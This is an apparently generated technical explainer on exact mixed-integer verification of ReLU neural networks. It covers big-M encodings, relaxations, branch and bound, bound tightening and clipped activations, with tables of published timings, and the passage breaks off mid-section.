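# How Activation and Layer Choices Affect Exact Verification of Neural Networks

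## What an exact encoding is and what makes it slow to solve

Neural network verification aims to prove that a trained network's output has a stated property for every input in a given set, or to find an input for which the property fails. The best-known such property is robustness. A classifier is robust around an image it labels correctly if changing each pixel by at most a small amount ε never changes the label. A changed image that gets a different label is called an adversarial example. Testing can find adversarial examples but cannot prove that there are none, because there are far too many nearby images to try.

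The networks are chains of layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. The usual activation in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Training fixes the weights, so at verification time the input is the only unknown, and only the activations are non-linear. They cause nearly all the difficulty, so a designer's choices about them affect how long a proof takes.

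Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, define the standard problem as proving that a property P holds of a network's output f(x) for every input x in a bounded set C. If P consists of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", a few extra layers at the end of the network can encode it, giving a single output that is positive on all of C exactly when the property is true. Verification then means minimising that output over C. A positive minimum proves the property, and if the minimum is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

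An exact method, also called complete, always ends in a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. An approximate method replaces the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger, simpler set that contains it. A property that holds throughout the larger set also holds for the network, but a failure somewhere in that set is inconclusive, because the network may never produce that output.

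Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how much this matters on networks including a small convolutional classifier of MNIST handwritten digits. They used ε = 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 for this classifier. A strong gradient-based attack produced wrong labels for 4.11% of the test images, and the best earlier approximate method left 5.82% without a proof of robustness. The exact share that could be given a wrong label was 4.38%. In practice everyone sets a time limit, so exact methods also leave some questions open, though more time reduces their number.

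### One ReLU as four inequalities

An exact encoding is a set of constraints whose solutions are exactly the network's input-output pairs in real arithmetic. The weighted sums are already linear equations, so they can be included unchanged. For the ReLU, Tjeng and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which has linear constraints over variables, some of which must be integers.

Let z be the input to a ReLU and y its output, and suppose we have already proved pre-activation bounds l ≤ z ≤ u. If u ≤ 0, then y = 0 for every allowed input, and if l ≥ 0, then y = z. In both cases the neuron is called stable because it stays on one linear piece, so a single linear equation describes it. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs a more complex encoding.

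For an unstable neuron, y must be at least 0 and at least z, because a maximum is no smaller than either of its arguments. That gives two inequalities that hold everywhere. Something must also keep y from rising too high. On the inactive piece the correct cap is y ≤ 0, and on the active piece it is y ≤ z, but imposing both together would be wrong. So the encoding introduces a binary variable a, which is 0 when the neuron is inactive and 1 when it is active, and uses it to lift whichever cap does not apply:

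- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 turns the third line into y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and the second line then forces z ≤ 0. The fourth line becomes 0 ≤ z − l, which holds for every allowed z. Setting a = 1 turns the fourth line into y ≤ z, so y = z, and the first line then forces z ≥ 0. The third line becomes y ≤ u, which also always holds. At z = 0, a can take either value, and y = 0 in both cases. The coefficients u and −l are the encoding's big-M constants, and they are the smallest that work because z may reach u or l.

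The price of an unstable ReLU is therefore one binary variable and four inequalities. A stable one costs no binary variable at all.

### The triangle

Solvers are fast on linear programs, where all variables are continuous, and slow when some variables must be whole numbers. They start with the LP relaxation, which drops the whole-number requirement and lets the variable a take any value between 0 and 1.

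What does the relaxed neuron allow? For a given z, a value y is possible if some a between 0 and 1 satisfies both caps. The third line demands a ≥ y/u. The fourth, rearranged (l is negative), demands a ≤ 1 − (y − z)/(−l). Such an a exists exactly when the lower demand does not exceed the upper one, and clearing the fractions leaves

y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, it encloses a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU follows the two lower edges, and the relaxation adds error by also allowing the points above them. The error is largest at z = 0, where the true value is 0 but the relaxation allows y to be as high as −u·l/(u − l). With l = −2 and u = 2, that is an error of 1.

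The triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph over the interval from l to u, so no set of linear constraints on z and y alone can be tighter. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a relaxation can be tighter if it also uses the fact that z is a weighted sum of bounded quantities, as some relaxations do.

### Branch and bound

A relaxation alone gives an approximate method. Branch and bound makes it exact by splitting the problem into cases until the relaxation settles each one. Suppose we want to prove that a network's output never exceeds a threshold t. The search keeps a list of open subproblems, which at the start contains only the whole problem.

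1. Take an open subproblem and solve its LP relaxation. The optimum is an upper bound on the output within that subproblem.
2. If the bound is at most t, or if the linear program has no solution, discard the subproblem. No counterexample can lie in it.
3. Otherwise take the input that the linear program found and run it through the real network. If the true output exceeds t, stop, because that input is a counterexample.
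4. Failing that, pick an unstable neuron whose binary variable is still free and put two new subproblems on the list, one with a = 0 and one with a = 1. Return to step 1.

When the list is empty, the property holds. The search must end because there are finitely many binary variables, and a subproblem with all of them fixed has no relaxed neurons, so its bound is exact.

Bunel and colleagues showed that several solvers with different origins are variants of this procedure. One is *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which extends the simplex method for linear programs. It splits on the same two cases but uses a looser relaxation, replacing the triangle's sloping edge with the flat cap y ≤ u. Other variants cut the input set in two instead of fixing a neuron, which Bunel and colleagues found effective for small problems with few inputs but often inadequate for large networks.

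### An example with two neurons

Let the inputs x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1], and let the network compute

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

The true maximum is 2. If both neurons are active, the output is 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one is active, the output is the sum or difference of two numbers, each between -1 and 1, so it is also at most 2. If neither is active, the output is 0.

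Both neurons have pre-activation bounds l = −2 and u = 2, so both are unstable, and the sloping edge of each triangle is z/2 + 1. Adding the two edges gives (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2, so the maximum of the LP relaxation is 3. This bound is too weak to prove y ≤ 2.5, even though the statement is true. The input that attains the maximum gives y = 2 in the actual network, so it isn't a counterexample, and the search has to branch.

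- Root, no neuron fixed: bound 3, still open.
  - First neuron inactive (x1 + x2 ≤ 0): bound 2, closed.
  - First neuron active (x1 + x2 ≥ 0): bound 3, still open.
    - Second neuron inactive as well (x1 − x2 ≤ 0): bound 2, closed.
    - Second neuron active as well (x1 − x2 ≥ 0): bound 2, closed.

With the first neuron inactive, the objective is at most the second neuron's triangle bound, (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which cannot exceed 2. With the first neuron active, the bound becomes (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which equals 3 at x1 = x2 = 1. At that point the second neuron's true output is 0 but the triangle allows 1, so the second neuron accounts for all of the error. Fixing the second neuron as inactive or active removes this error, because the objective is then x1 + x2 or 2·x1 respectively, and neither exceeds 2.

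The proof in this small example takes five nodes, and so five linear programs, one more than checking all four on-off patterns of the two neurons directly. Branch and bound solves fewer linear programs than brute force only when a bound closes a node high in the tree, with many neurons still unfixed beneath it.

The threshold affects difficulty as much as the network does, and the hard cases are true properties with a small margin. The root bound is enough to prove y ≤ 3 without branching. For thresholds of at least 2 but less than 3, the tree has these five nodes. Below 2 the property is false, and running the root's solution through the network immediately gives a counterexample.

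A pair of unstable neurons does not always force the solver to branch. Bunel and colleagues use a toy network that computes −ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2) with inputs in [−2, 2], and try to prove that its output stays above −5. The slopes of the two triangles' upper edges cancel, so the relaxed output cannot fall below −4, which proves the property without branching. Real networks can also need little branching. On the small MNIST classifier mentioned earlier, the solver of Tjeng and colleagues explored 1.91 nodes per image on average, with a median of 0.

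### Size and tightness

The running time of such a search is roughly the number of nodes multiplied by the time to solve one linear program. It depends mainly on two features of the encoding.

Size is the number of variables and constraints. It determines how long each linear program takes to solve, which Bunel and colleagues identify as a bottleneck as networks grow. The number of binary variables also limits the search tree, which has at most 2^k leaves for k unstable neurons. Tightness is how close the LP relaxation comes to the network's true set of values, and it determines how far below 2^k the number of leaves stays.

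Two encodings of the same size can differ considerably in tightness. Suppose we knew only that each pre-activation in the example above lies between −4 and 4. The encoding would still be exact, with the same two binary variables and eight inequalities. But the sloping edges would rise to z/2 + 2, and the root bound would go from 3 to 5. The node with the first neuron inactive would have a bound of 3 instead of 2, so it would no longer close, and the proof of y ≤ 2.5 would need all seven nodes of the full tree. When Katz and colleagues ran a commercial MILP solver as a baseline, they used an encoding with one "very large positive constant" in place of both bounds. That encoding is also exact, but its relaxation barely limits a ReLU's output from above.

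Timings that Tjeng and colleagues collected on five MNIST classifiers at ε = 0.1 suggest that network size alone is a poor guide to solving time. Averages are per test image, and the last column shows how many of the nine wrong digits the bounds ruled out before the search began.

| Network and training | ReLUs in total | Unstable ReLUs | Mean time (s) | Wrong labels ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
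| Large convolutional, trained on a linear-programming bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46.3 | 6.87 |
| Small convolutional, trained on a linear-programming bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 | 6.57 |
| Small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 135.7 | 3.14 |
| Fully connected, two hidden layers, trained on adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 | 4.77 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer, trained on a semidefinite-programming bound | 500 | 298 | 312.4 | 0.00 |

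The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one takes almost forty times as long to verify as the other. The network with 500 neurons is the slowest, taking nearly seven times as long as the one with 48,064, although the two have about the same number of unstable neurons. Tjeng and colleagues conclude that solve time correlates with the number of unstable ReLUs and the number of labels the bounds have not ruled out, and only weakly with the total number of neurons. That seems right, but five networks with different shapes and training methods are too few to separate the effect of unstable ReLUs from that of remaining labels. The slowest network is also the only one for which the bounds ruled out no labels. Training clearly matters a lot here, so it is difficult to call an architecture easy or hard to verify in itself.

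### Why no encoding is fast in every case

Exact verification of a ReLU network means deciding whether any input satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Katz and colleagues showed that this problem is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds them quickly in every case, and most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists.

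The proof translates a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the puzzle is to make all the clauses true at once. Each variable becomes an input that is 0 or 1, and "not A" becomes 1 − A. For a clause with entries q1, q2 and q3, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these expressions, and the question is whether the sum can reach the number of clauses. A method that could always answer that question quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

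In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and closed gaps in the original argument. A network accepts fractions as well as 0 and 1, so Katz and colleagues had tried to keep every input within a tiny distance δ of 0 or 1 with a device built from two ReLUs. But the device allows any input between 0 and 1, including 2δ. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

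They also gave a new argument that solutions can be checked quickly. The certificate records which linear piece each ReLU is on, rather than an input, which might need unboundedly many digits. A linear program then checks whether any input matches those pieces and satisfies the query's constraints. In MILP terms, the certificate is a setting of the binary variables.

The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. A stable neuron adds only a linear equation, so the limit needs to apply only to the unstable ones. Restricting the network's shape or its weights helps much less. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and one output, and also when every weight and bias is one of three values (one negative, zero and one positive).

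A yes answer is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. A no answer means that no such input exists, so the network is robust, but no comparably short certificate is known for this in general, and the evidence may be an entire search tree. This is the worst case, and some networks are easier to verify. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified had 300 ReLUs each, which allows about 10^90 on-off patterns, but their solver proved several properties because it could leave many of the ReLUs unsplit.

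### Exact over the real numbers

An exact encoding is exact only in real arithmetic. Computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation, and the solver usually rounds as well.

Rounding can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, the activation x/(1 + |x|), which mathematically never decreases as x grows. But in 32-bit arithmetic, it returns 0.9375 at 15 and roughly 0.93749994 at a number about three millionths larger. Rounding also makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, so two software libraries can produce slightly different outputs for the same network and image.

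Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to attack the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They searched for images that the verifier barely certifies as robust, then made tiny random changes to a neighbouring image until rounding error made the running network assign a wrong label. The certificates were therefore false for the network as deployed. They conclude that a verifier that ignores rounding gives no guarantee against an attacker who chooses the inputs, and that tuning its tolerances does not fix this.

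Their attack depends on thin margins. The proof of y ≤ 2.5 in the two-neuron example has a margin of 0.5, while 32-bit rounding errors on numbers of that size are a few ten-millionths. A proof of y ≤ 2 would have no margin. Large networks accumulate more rounding error than two neurons do, and nobody knows the margin in advance for an input that an adversary picks.

Verifying the program code itself, including its rounding, would remove the problem, but the tools are far from ready. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 small programs, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. On average, the verifiers returned a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%.

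## Bounded inputs and bounded activations

The ReLU encoding uses the pre-activation bounds l and u as coefficients, so both must be finite. No other set of linear constraints avoids this requirement. If z had no lower bound, every inequality in the encoding would have to hold at y = 0, a = 0 for z = −1, −10, −100 and so on. A linear inequality that holds however far z falls from one point also holds however far z falls from any other point that satisfies it. The point z = 5, y = 5, a = 1 is a correct ReLU output and satisfies every inequality, so z = 2, y = 5, a = 1 must satisfy them too, although a ReLU outputs 2 when z = 2. The same argument with z rising shows that u must be finite, and adding binary variables does not remove either requirement.

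Many solvers accept indicator constraints, rules such as "if a = 0 then y ≤ 0" that contain no constant. The tutorial *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) describes them as a way to let the solver calculate the constants. But Grimstad and Andersson (2019) warn in *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs* that such formulations tend to produce very hard problems, so most people still compute the bounds themselves.

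Bounds that are too narrow make the encoding wrong. For example, the two-neuron network from the previous section is y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with inputs between −1 and 1. If u is set to 0.5 for both neurons instead of 2, the constraint y ≤ u·a limits each neuron's output to 0.5, which excludes some valid inputs. The maximum of the encoding falls from 2 to 1, so the solver reports a proof that y ≤ 1.5, even though the network can output 2.

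Bounds that are too wide keep the encoding exact in theory but can cause numerical errors. Solvers treat a binary variable as an integer if it is within a small tolerance of 0 or 1. If the tolerance is 0.00001 and the upper bound u is 1,000,000, a neuron whose binary variable a is 0.00001 counts as inactive but can still output 10.

### Interval arithmetic

In a robustness query, the bounds come from the input set. Each pixel x may move by at most ε and must stay between 0 and 1, so it ranges from max(0, x − ε) to min(1, x + ε). If the inputs of a neuron range over intervals [p_i, q_i], and the neuron has weights w_i and bias b, then its pre-activation lies between

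- l = b + Σ min(w_i·p_i, w_i·q_i)
- u = b + Σ max(w_i·p_i, w_i·q_i)

The upper bound uses the top of each input's interval where the weight is positive and the bottom where it is negative. After the ReLU, the output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u), which become p and q for the next layer. This method, called interval arithmetic, takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

The bounds are exact for the first layer because pixels vary independently and can all take their worst values at once. They can be loose for deeper layers because the outputs of one layer all depend on the same image, so the values that would be worst for a neuron in the next layer may never occur together.

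The error can build up quickly. Subtracting the two formulas gives

u − l = Σ |w_i|·(q_i − p_i),

so the width of a neuron's interval is the sum of its input widths weighted by the absolute weights. Weights of opposite sign never cancel. A ReLU whose interval is symmetric around 0 halves the width, so in a network with roughly symmetric intervals the widths grow from layer to layer whenever the absolute weights into a neuron add up to more than 2.

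A small chain of layers makes this concrete. Start with one input x between −1 and 1 and let z1 = x. Each layer has two neurons, which receive z and −z, and the next value is

z_next = 2·ReLU(z) + 2·ReLU(−z) − 1.

For any z, one of the two ReLUs returns 0 and the other returns |z|, so z_next = 2|z| − 1. If z lies between −1 and 1, so does z_next, and the true range is therefore [−1, 1] at every depth.

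Interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs as independent. In the first layer each can reach 1, so the upper bound on z2 is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, although both can't be 1 at once. The lower bound stays at −1. In the second layer the first ReLU can then reach 3 and the other 1, which gives an upper bound of 6 + 2 − 1 = 7. The next upper bounds are 15 and 31, and the upper bound on z10 is 1,023, although its true maximum is still 1.

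If a solver uses these bounds as its constants, the relaxation of the whole chain also gets worse with depth. The relaxation's limits on z2, z3, z4 and z5 are 1, 3, 7 and 15, the same doubling delayed by one layer.

### Tightening the bounds with linear programs

A slower method accounts for the dependencies between neurons. For each neuron, it solves two linear programs to maximise and minimise the pre-activation, subject to the relaxed encoding of the earlier layers. The relaxation contains every true behaviour of the network, so the optima are valid bounds. The method works from the first layer to the last, so that each layer's new bounds tighten the relaxation for the next.

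On the chain, this gives the true bounds. With bounds −1 and 1, the triangle's sloping edge gives ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2 and ReLU(−z) ≤ (1 − z)/2. The right-hand sides add up to 1 for every z, so z_next is at most 1, and the same argument applies to the next layer. On real networks, the bounds from the linear programs are somewhat loose.

Solving the full MILP for each neuron gives the tightest possible bounds. Tjeng and colleagues point out that this search can stop early, since the best bound proven so far is always valid. Even so, computing the bounds may take more time than they save.

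Grimstad and Andersson measured this trade-off on optimisation problems that contain networks in place of complicated functions. In one test they minimised one network's output while requiring a second network's output to equal a given constant. Each row below averages five problems, with 600 seconds allowed for each, and each cell gives the seconds spent computing bounds plus the seconds spent solving.

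| Networks | Interval arithmetic | Linear programs | MILPs, one-second cap each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 inputs, hidden layers of 50 and 20 | 0.08 + 3.5 | 0.4 + 1.6 | 7.7 + 1.2 |
| 5 inputs, hidden layers of 50, 30 and 30 | 0.16 + 204 (4 of 5 solved) | 2.3 + 138 (4 of 5 solved) | 96 + 13 |
| 6 inputs, hidden layers of 80, 40 and 40 | 0.3 + 433 (2 of 5 solved) | 6 + 295 (3 of 5 solved) | 196 + 78 |

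Tighter bounds always shortened the solving, but only on the larger networks was the time saved greater than the time spent computing the bounds. With three inputs or fewer, plain interval arithmetic was fastest overall.

The hardest test planned production for an oil field, with ten networks modelling eight wells and two pipelines. For the deeper version, the solver found no workable plan in an hour with interval or linear-programming bounds. Exact bounds took 10,161 seconds to compute, but the solver then finished in 5 seconds. Part of that gain came from known limits on the networks' outputs, which the exact method could use to tighten bounds in earlier layers. On the shallower version, however, the solver finished in 2,383 seconds with one set of bounds, while another set that was at least as tight still left a gap of 15.5% after an hour.

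An oil company can reuse such bounds each time it replans, but robustness proofs usually need new bounds for each image because each image has its own small input region. The time spent computing the bounds is therefore part of the total time for each proof.

### Three ablations on one MNIST network

Tjeng and colleagues removed features of their verifier one at a time and timed it after each removal. They used the version of the previous section's small convolutional network that was trained on a linear-programming bound, at ε = 0.1. Times are mean seconds per image. The 1,200-second limit applied to solving but not to computing bounds.

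| Feature removed | Total | Computing bounds | Solving | Timed out | Median nodes | Mean nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 3.44 | 0.08 | 0% | 0 | 1.9 |
| Progressive tightening | 7.77 | 7.66 | 0.11 | 0% | 0 | 1.9 |
| Small input region when computing bounds | 57.96 | 1.49 | 56.47 | 0.47% | 65 | 650 |
| Separate lower and upper constants | 4,598 | 4,465 | 133 | 3% | 105 | 1,279 |

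Progressive tightening tries interval arithmetic first and runs linear programs only on neurons that remain unstable, because a sharper bound on a stable neuron would not improve the encoding. Removing progressive tightening roughly doubled the time and left the search tree unchanged, as expected, since it only avoids unnecessary work.

In the next test, the verifier computed its bounds for all possible images, with every pixel free to range from 0 to 1, and applied the ε limit only afterwards. The encoding remained exact, because bounds that hold for every image also hold for images near the one being verified. But a pixel that can move by 0.1 in each direction has an interval of width 0.2, and a black pixel, which can only get brighter, has one of width 0.1. Widening both to 1 makes the intervals in the first layer five to ten times as wide, which also widens the intervals in later layers.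 Neurons that are stable near one image are often unstable over all images. The solver therefore had more binary variables and looser triangle relaxations, and solving time rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds.

The total of 57.96 seconds excludes a one-time calculation of the reusable bounds, which took 3,593 seconds. Spread over the 10,000 MNIST test images, this calculation would add about 0.4 seconds per image, so excluding it makes little difference.

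The last test replaced l and u in each neuron's encoding with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. Several earlier verifiers did the same. For a neuron with l = −0.1 and u = 5, the triangle relaxation with the original bounds has an error of about 0.1 at z = 0. With M = 5, the error is 2.5. Symmetric bounds therefore loosen the relaxation most for neurons whose original bounds almost determine the sign of z. When the original bounds do determine the sign, replacing them with −M and M loses that information.

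Of the 4,598 seconds, 133 went on solving and 4,465 on computing bounds. Tjeng and colleagues do not explain why the bounds took so long. Running more linear programs can't be the whole reason, because the verifier without progressive tightening ran them on every neuron past the first layer and needed 7.66 seconds. The network has about 1,700 neurons past the first layer, so there were at most about 3,400 linear programs, and they must have averaged more than a second each. The programs probably became much larger and harder as the encodings of earlier layers lost their stable neurons and thin triangles.

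The factors of 16 and 1,300 come from one network whose training suits this kind of relaxation, and over 95% of the images needed no branching on that network. The effect is smaller for a network that already has many unstable neurons, so these factors are not reliable estimates for other networks.

### Activations with a ceiling

A ReLU's output has no upper limit, which is what allows the interval bounds in the chain to double at every layer. A clipped ReLU has a ceiling c:

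y = min(c, max(0, z)).

ReLU6 is the version with c = 6. Hard tanh limits z to between −1 and 1. It is the version with c = 2, with 1 added to the input and 1 subtracted from the output.

Since the output lies between 0 and c, the width of the next layer's interval is at most c times the sum of the absolute weights, however many layers came before. With c = 2, the interval bounds in the chain above are 1, 3, 5, 5, 5 and so on, instead of 1, 3, 7, 15, 31. The chain still computes the same function, because its true values never reach 2.

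The function now has three linear pieces, and one binary variable can't tell three cases apart. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, use two, here called a1 and a2, for a neuron with l < 0 and u > c:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ c·a1
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a1)
- y ≥ c·a2
- y ≥ z − (u − c)·a2
- a1 ≥ a2

When a1 and a2 are both 0, y = 0 and z cannot be positive. When a1 = 1 and a2 = 0, the third and fifth lines force y = z, and the first two keep z between 0 and c. When both are 1, the second and fourth lines force y = c, and the third requires z ≥ c. The last line rules out a1 = 0 with a2 = 1. If the upper bound on z is at most c, the ordinary ReLU encoding is enough.

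The relaxation also changes from a triangle to a four-sided region, derived the same way, with corners (l, 0), (0, 0), (u, c) and (c, c). Its upper edge rises from (l, 0) to (c, c), and its lower edge runs from (0, 0) to (u, c), below the true function. With l = −4, u = 4 and c = 2, the relaxed output can reach 1.33 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. An ordinary ReLU with the same bounds would allow 2 there. But at z = 2, the relaxed output can be as low as 1 where the true output is 2, while an ordinary ReLU's relaxation never falls below the true output.

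### What 1,080 small networks showed

Plate and colleagues trained 1,080 networks to imitate three standard test functions of two variables: Peaks, Ackley and Himmelblau. The networks had 1 to 10 hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons and used a ReLU that was either uncapped or capped at 2 or 5. Training used ℓ1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights, at one of six strengths, including zero. The Gurobi solver then had 300 seconds per problem to find the exact minimum of each network's output over the function's whole domain, which for Peaks is the square from −2 to 2 in both variables.

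Besides clipping and linear-programming bounds, they tested a rescaling that leaves the network's function unchanged. Since ReLU(s·z) = s·ReLU(z) for any positive s, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by s and divide its outgoing weights by s. They chose the factors that minimize the sum of the absolute values of the weights and biases.

The table compares each change with otherwise similar cases without it. It gives bound width, number of linear regions and time as ratios, so a value below 1 is a reduction. A linear region is a part of the input space where the network is a single affine function.

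| Change | Problems solved, with / without | Bound width | Stable neurons (percentage points) | Linear regions | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 2 | 609 / 608 of 720 | 0.415 | +2.9 | 1.094 | 0.931 |
| Ceiling of 5 | 606 / 608 of 720 | 0.560 | +1.1 | 1.055 | 0.974 |
| Linear-programming bounds | 912 / 911 of 1,080 | 0.541 | +5.5 | 1 | 0.570 |
| Rescaling | 307 / 303 of 360 | 0.388 | 0 | 1 | 0.936 |
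| Rescaling, then linear-programming bounds | 299 / 303 of 360 | 0.160 | +7.2 | 1 | 0.467 |
| ℓ1 penalty of 0.00001 | 352 / 151 of 360 | 0.052 | +12.2 | 0.817 | 0.109 |
| ℓ1 penalty of 0.001 | 349 / 151 of 360 | 0.009 | +37.9 | 0.283 | 0.028 |
| Dropout of 10% (Peaks only) | 146 / 217 of 240 | 12.761 | −20.4 | 4.098 | 5.825 |

The time ratios include only problems that the solver finished both with and without the change, so they leave out problems it could finish within 300 seconds in only one of the two cases. The counts of solved problems do include these, and clipping, rescaling and better bounds barely changed the counts.

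A ceiling of 2 shrank the bounds to 0.415 of their former width but cut the time by only about 7%. Plate and colleagues attribute this to the extra binary variables and the slightly larger number of linear regions, which offset the gain from smaller constants. The new error on the lower side of the relaxation probably adds time too. The ceiling also made few neurons stable, so most neurons still needed binary variables, and many needed two.

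Rescaling shows more clearly that the size of a constant means little by itself. Multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by s scales its true values, interval bounds and triangle by the same factor. Dividing the outgoing weights by s then gives the next layer the same numbers as before. The relaxation changes only in its units, so in exact arithmetic it gives the same bound at every node of the search. In the table, consistent with this, rescaling changed neither the number of stable neurons nor the number of regions. The remaining 6% presumably comes from rounding, tolerances and solver choices.

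By the same reasoning, rescaling should add nothing to linear-programming bounds, yet the combination reached 0.467, against 0.570 for the bounds alone. The whole gap may be due to the two figures covering different networks. Rescaling works only for plain ReLUs, so the figure for the combination excludes clipped networks, while the figure for the bounds alone includes them. On clipped networks, the linear programs tightened the bounds noticeably only in the first few layers. Plate and colleagues also caution that a few outliers may drive the combination's average speed-up.

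A bound closer to the neuron's true range helps. The linear programs and the ceiling of 5 reduced the average width by about the same amount, to 0.541 and 0.560 respectively, but the linear programs did not change the network or require extra binary variables. They cut the time to 0.570.

Regularisation changed far more, because it trains a different network. It shrank the true ranges as well as the bounds, made more neurons stable, and at the stronger settings reduced the number of linear regions. The strongest penalties made the networks less accurate, especially at approximating Ackley's function, while moderate ones sometimes improved accuracy. Dropout, by contrast, made the bounds about 13 times as wide, and solving took almost six times as long. It switches off random neurons during training, so the network learns to spread its computation over redundant ones.

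### Growth with depth, measured

In a ten-layer ReLU network from this study, the interval bounds grew exponentially with depth, as in the chain. Linear programs reduced the last layer's bounds by a factor of about 100, but the bounds still grew with depth from a lower start. When activations were capped at 5, the interval bounds stayed roughly constant across layers.

Without regularisation, solve times rose closely with depth. For these networks with 50 neurons per layer, the solver could not find a proven minimum for any with more than four hidden layers, and for Ackley's function it failed at three or more. With moderate regularisation, the solver finished almost all of the networks within the time limit, including those with ten layers.

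*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found the same pattern on models of chemical processes. The researchers trained five networks with eight hidden layers of 30 neurons on simulations of a gasifier, which turns biomass into gas. Without regularisation, the solver finished none of them in two hours, even with tighter bounds from linear programming. With a small ℓ1 penalty, it finished all five, in an average of 19 seconds with its default bounds and 2.5 seconds with the linear-programming bounds. The average prediction error rose only from 0.0011 to 0.0012.

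All of these experiments minimize or maximize a network's output over its whole input domain, and none is a robustness proof. On such a domain many neurons do switch between their linear pieces, so even the tightest bounds cannot make them stable. A robustness proof covers a small region around one image, where better bounds can remove binary variables, as they did in the MNIST ablation. A ceiling might help more there, since a neuron whose bounds lie entirely above it is constant and needs no binary variable. It might also help less, if the bounds are already narrow enough to show that neurons never reach it. The experiments with two inputs don't show which effect would be larger on images, which have far more inputs.

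## How tight the encoding of one neuron can be

The four inequalities for an unstable ReLU do not account for which inputs produced the pre-activation, so the encoding can be much less tight, even when the pre-activation bounds are exact.

In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) distinguish two grades of tightness. An encoding is sharp if its LP relaxation, projected onto the inputs and outputs, equals the convex hull of the encoded function, which is the set of all weighted averages of true input-output points. A sharp encoding is also ideal if the binary variables are integers at every corner of the relaxation. Encodings with several binary variables, such as those for the maximum of many values, can also be hereditarily sharp, an intermediate grade in which the encoding stays sharp after branching fixes any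 of the binaries.

The corners of an encoding matter because linear programming solvers usually return one. For example, a ReLU with input bounds −2 and 2 can be encoded with the loose constant 4 in both upper bounds on y, plus the triangle's upper edge y ≤ z/2 + 1 as an extra constraint. This encoding is sharp, but one of its corners is z = 2, y = 2, a = 0.5. The output there is correct, but the binary variable a is still fractional, so a solver may branch unnecessarily.

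### One input or several

If a ReLU's input is a single number z, the standard encoding is ideal. Its four inequalities enclose a tetrahedron in the space of z, y and a, with corners (l, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (u, u, 1), and a is 0 or 1 at every corner.

In a network, z is a weighted sum, and the standard encoding is no longer sharp. In the two-neuron example, the first neuron is ReLU(x1 + x2) with inputs between −1 and 1. At x1 = 1, x2 = −1, the pre-activation and the true output are both 0, but the triangle allows an output of 1, the average of the outputs at z = −2 and z = 2. Those values of z come from the inputs (−1, −1) and (1, 1), whose average is (0, 0), not (1, −1). The hull allows only the true output at (1, −1), because that point is a corner of the input square and can't be an average of other points in the square.

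The error of the standard relaxation grows with fan-in, the number of inputs with non-zero weight. Anderson and colleagues take n inputs between −γ and γ, all with weight 1, and set half of them to γ and half to −γ. The true output is 0 and the hull allows only 0, but the standard relaxation allows values up to γn/2. The gap disappears at some other inputs. With n = 2 and γ = 1, for example, both the hull and the standard relaxation allow an output of 1 at (0, 0), because (0, 0) is the average of (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The standard relaxation is weakest near the boundary of the input range, where the solutions of linear programs tend to lie.

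### One inequality for each subset of inputs

A tighter encoding has to keep track of the separate inputs. Let t_i = w_i·x_i be the contribution of input i, with bounds L_i ≤ t_i ≤ U_i, and let b be the bias. Now split each contribution into a part s_i that belongs to the active case and a remainder that belongs to the inactive case:

- L_i·a ≤ s_i ≤ U_i·a
- L_i·(1 − a) ≤ t_i − s_i ≤ U_i·(1 − a)
- y = Σ s_i + b·a
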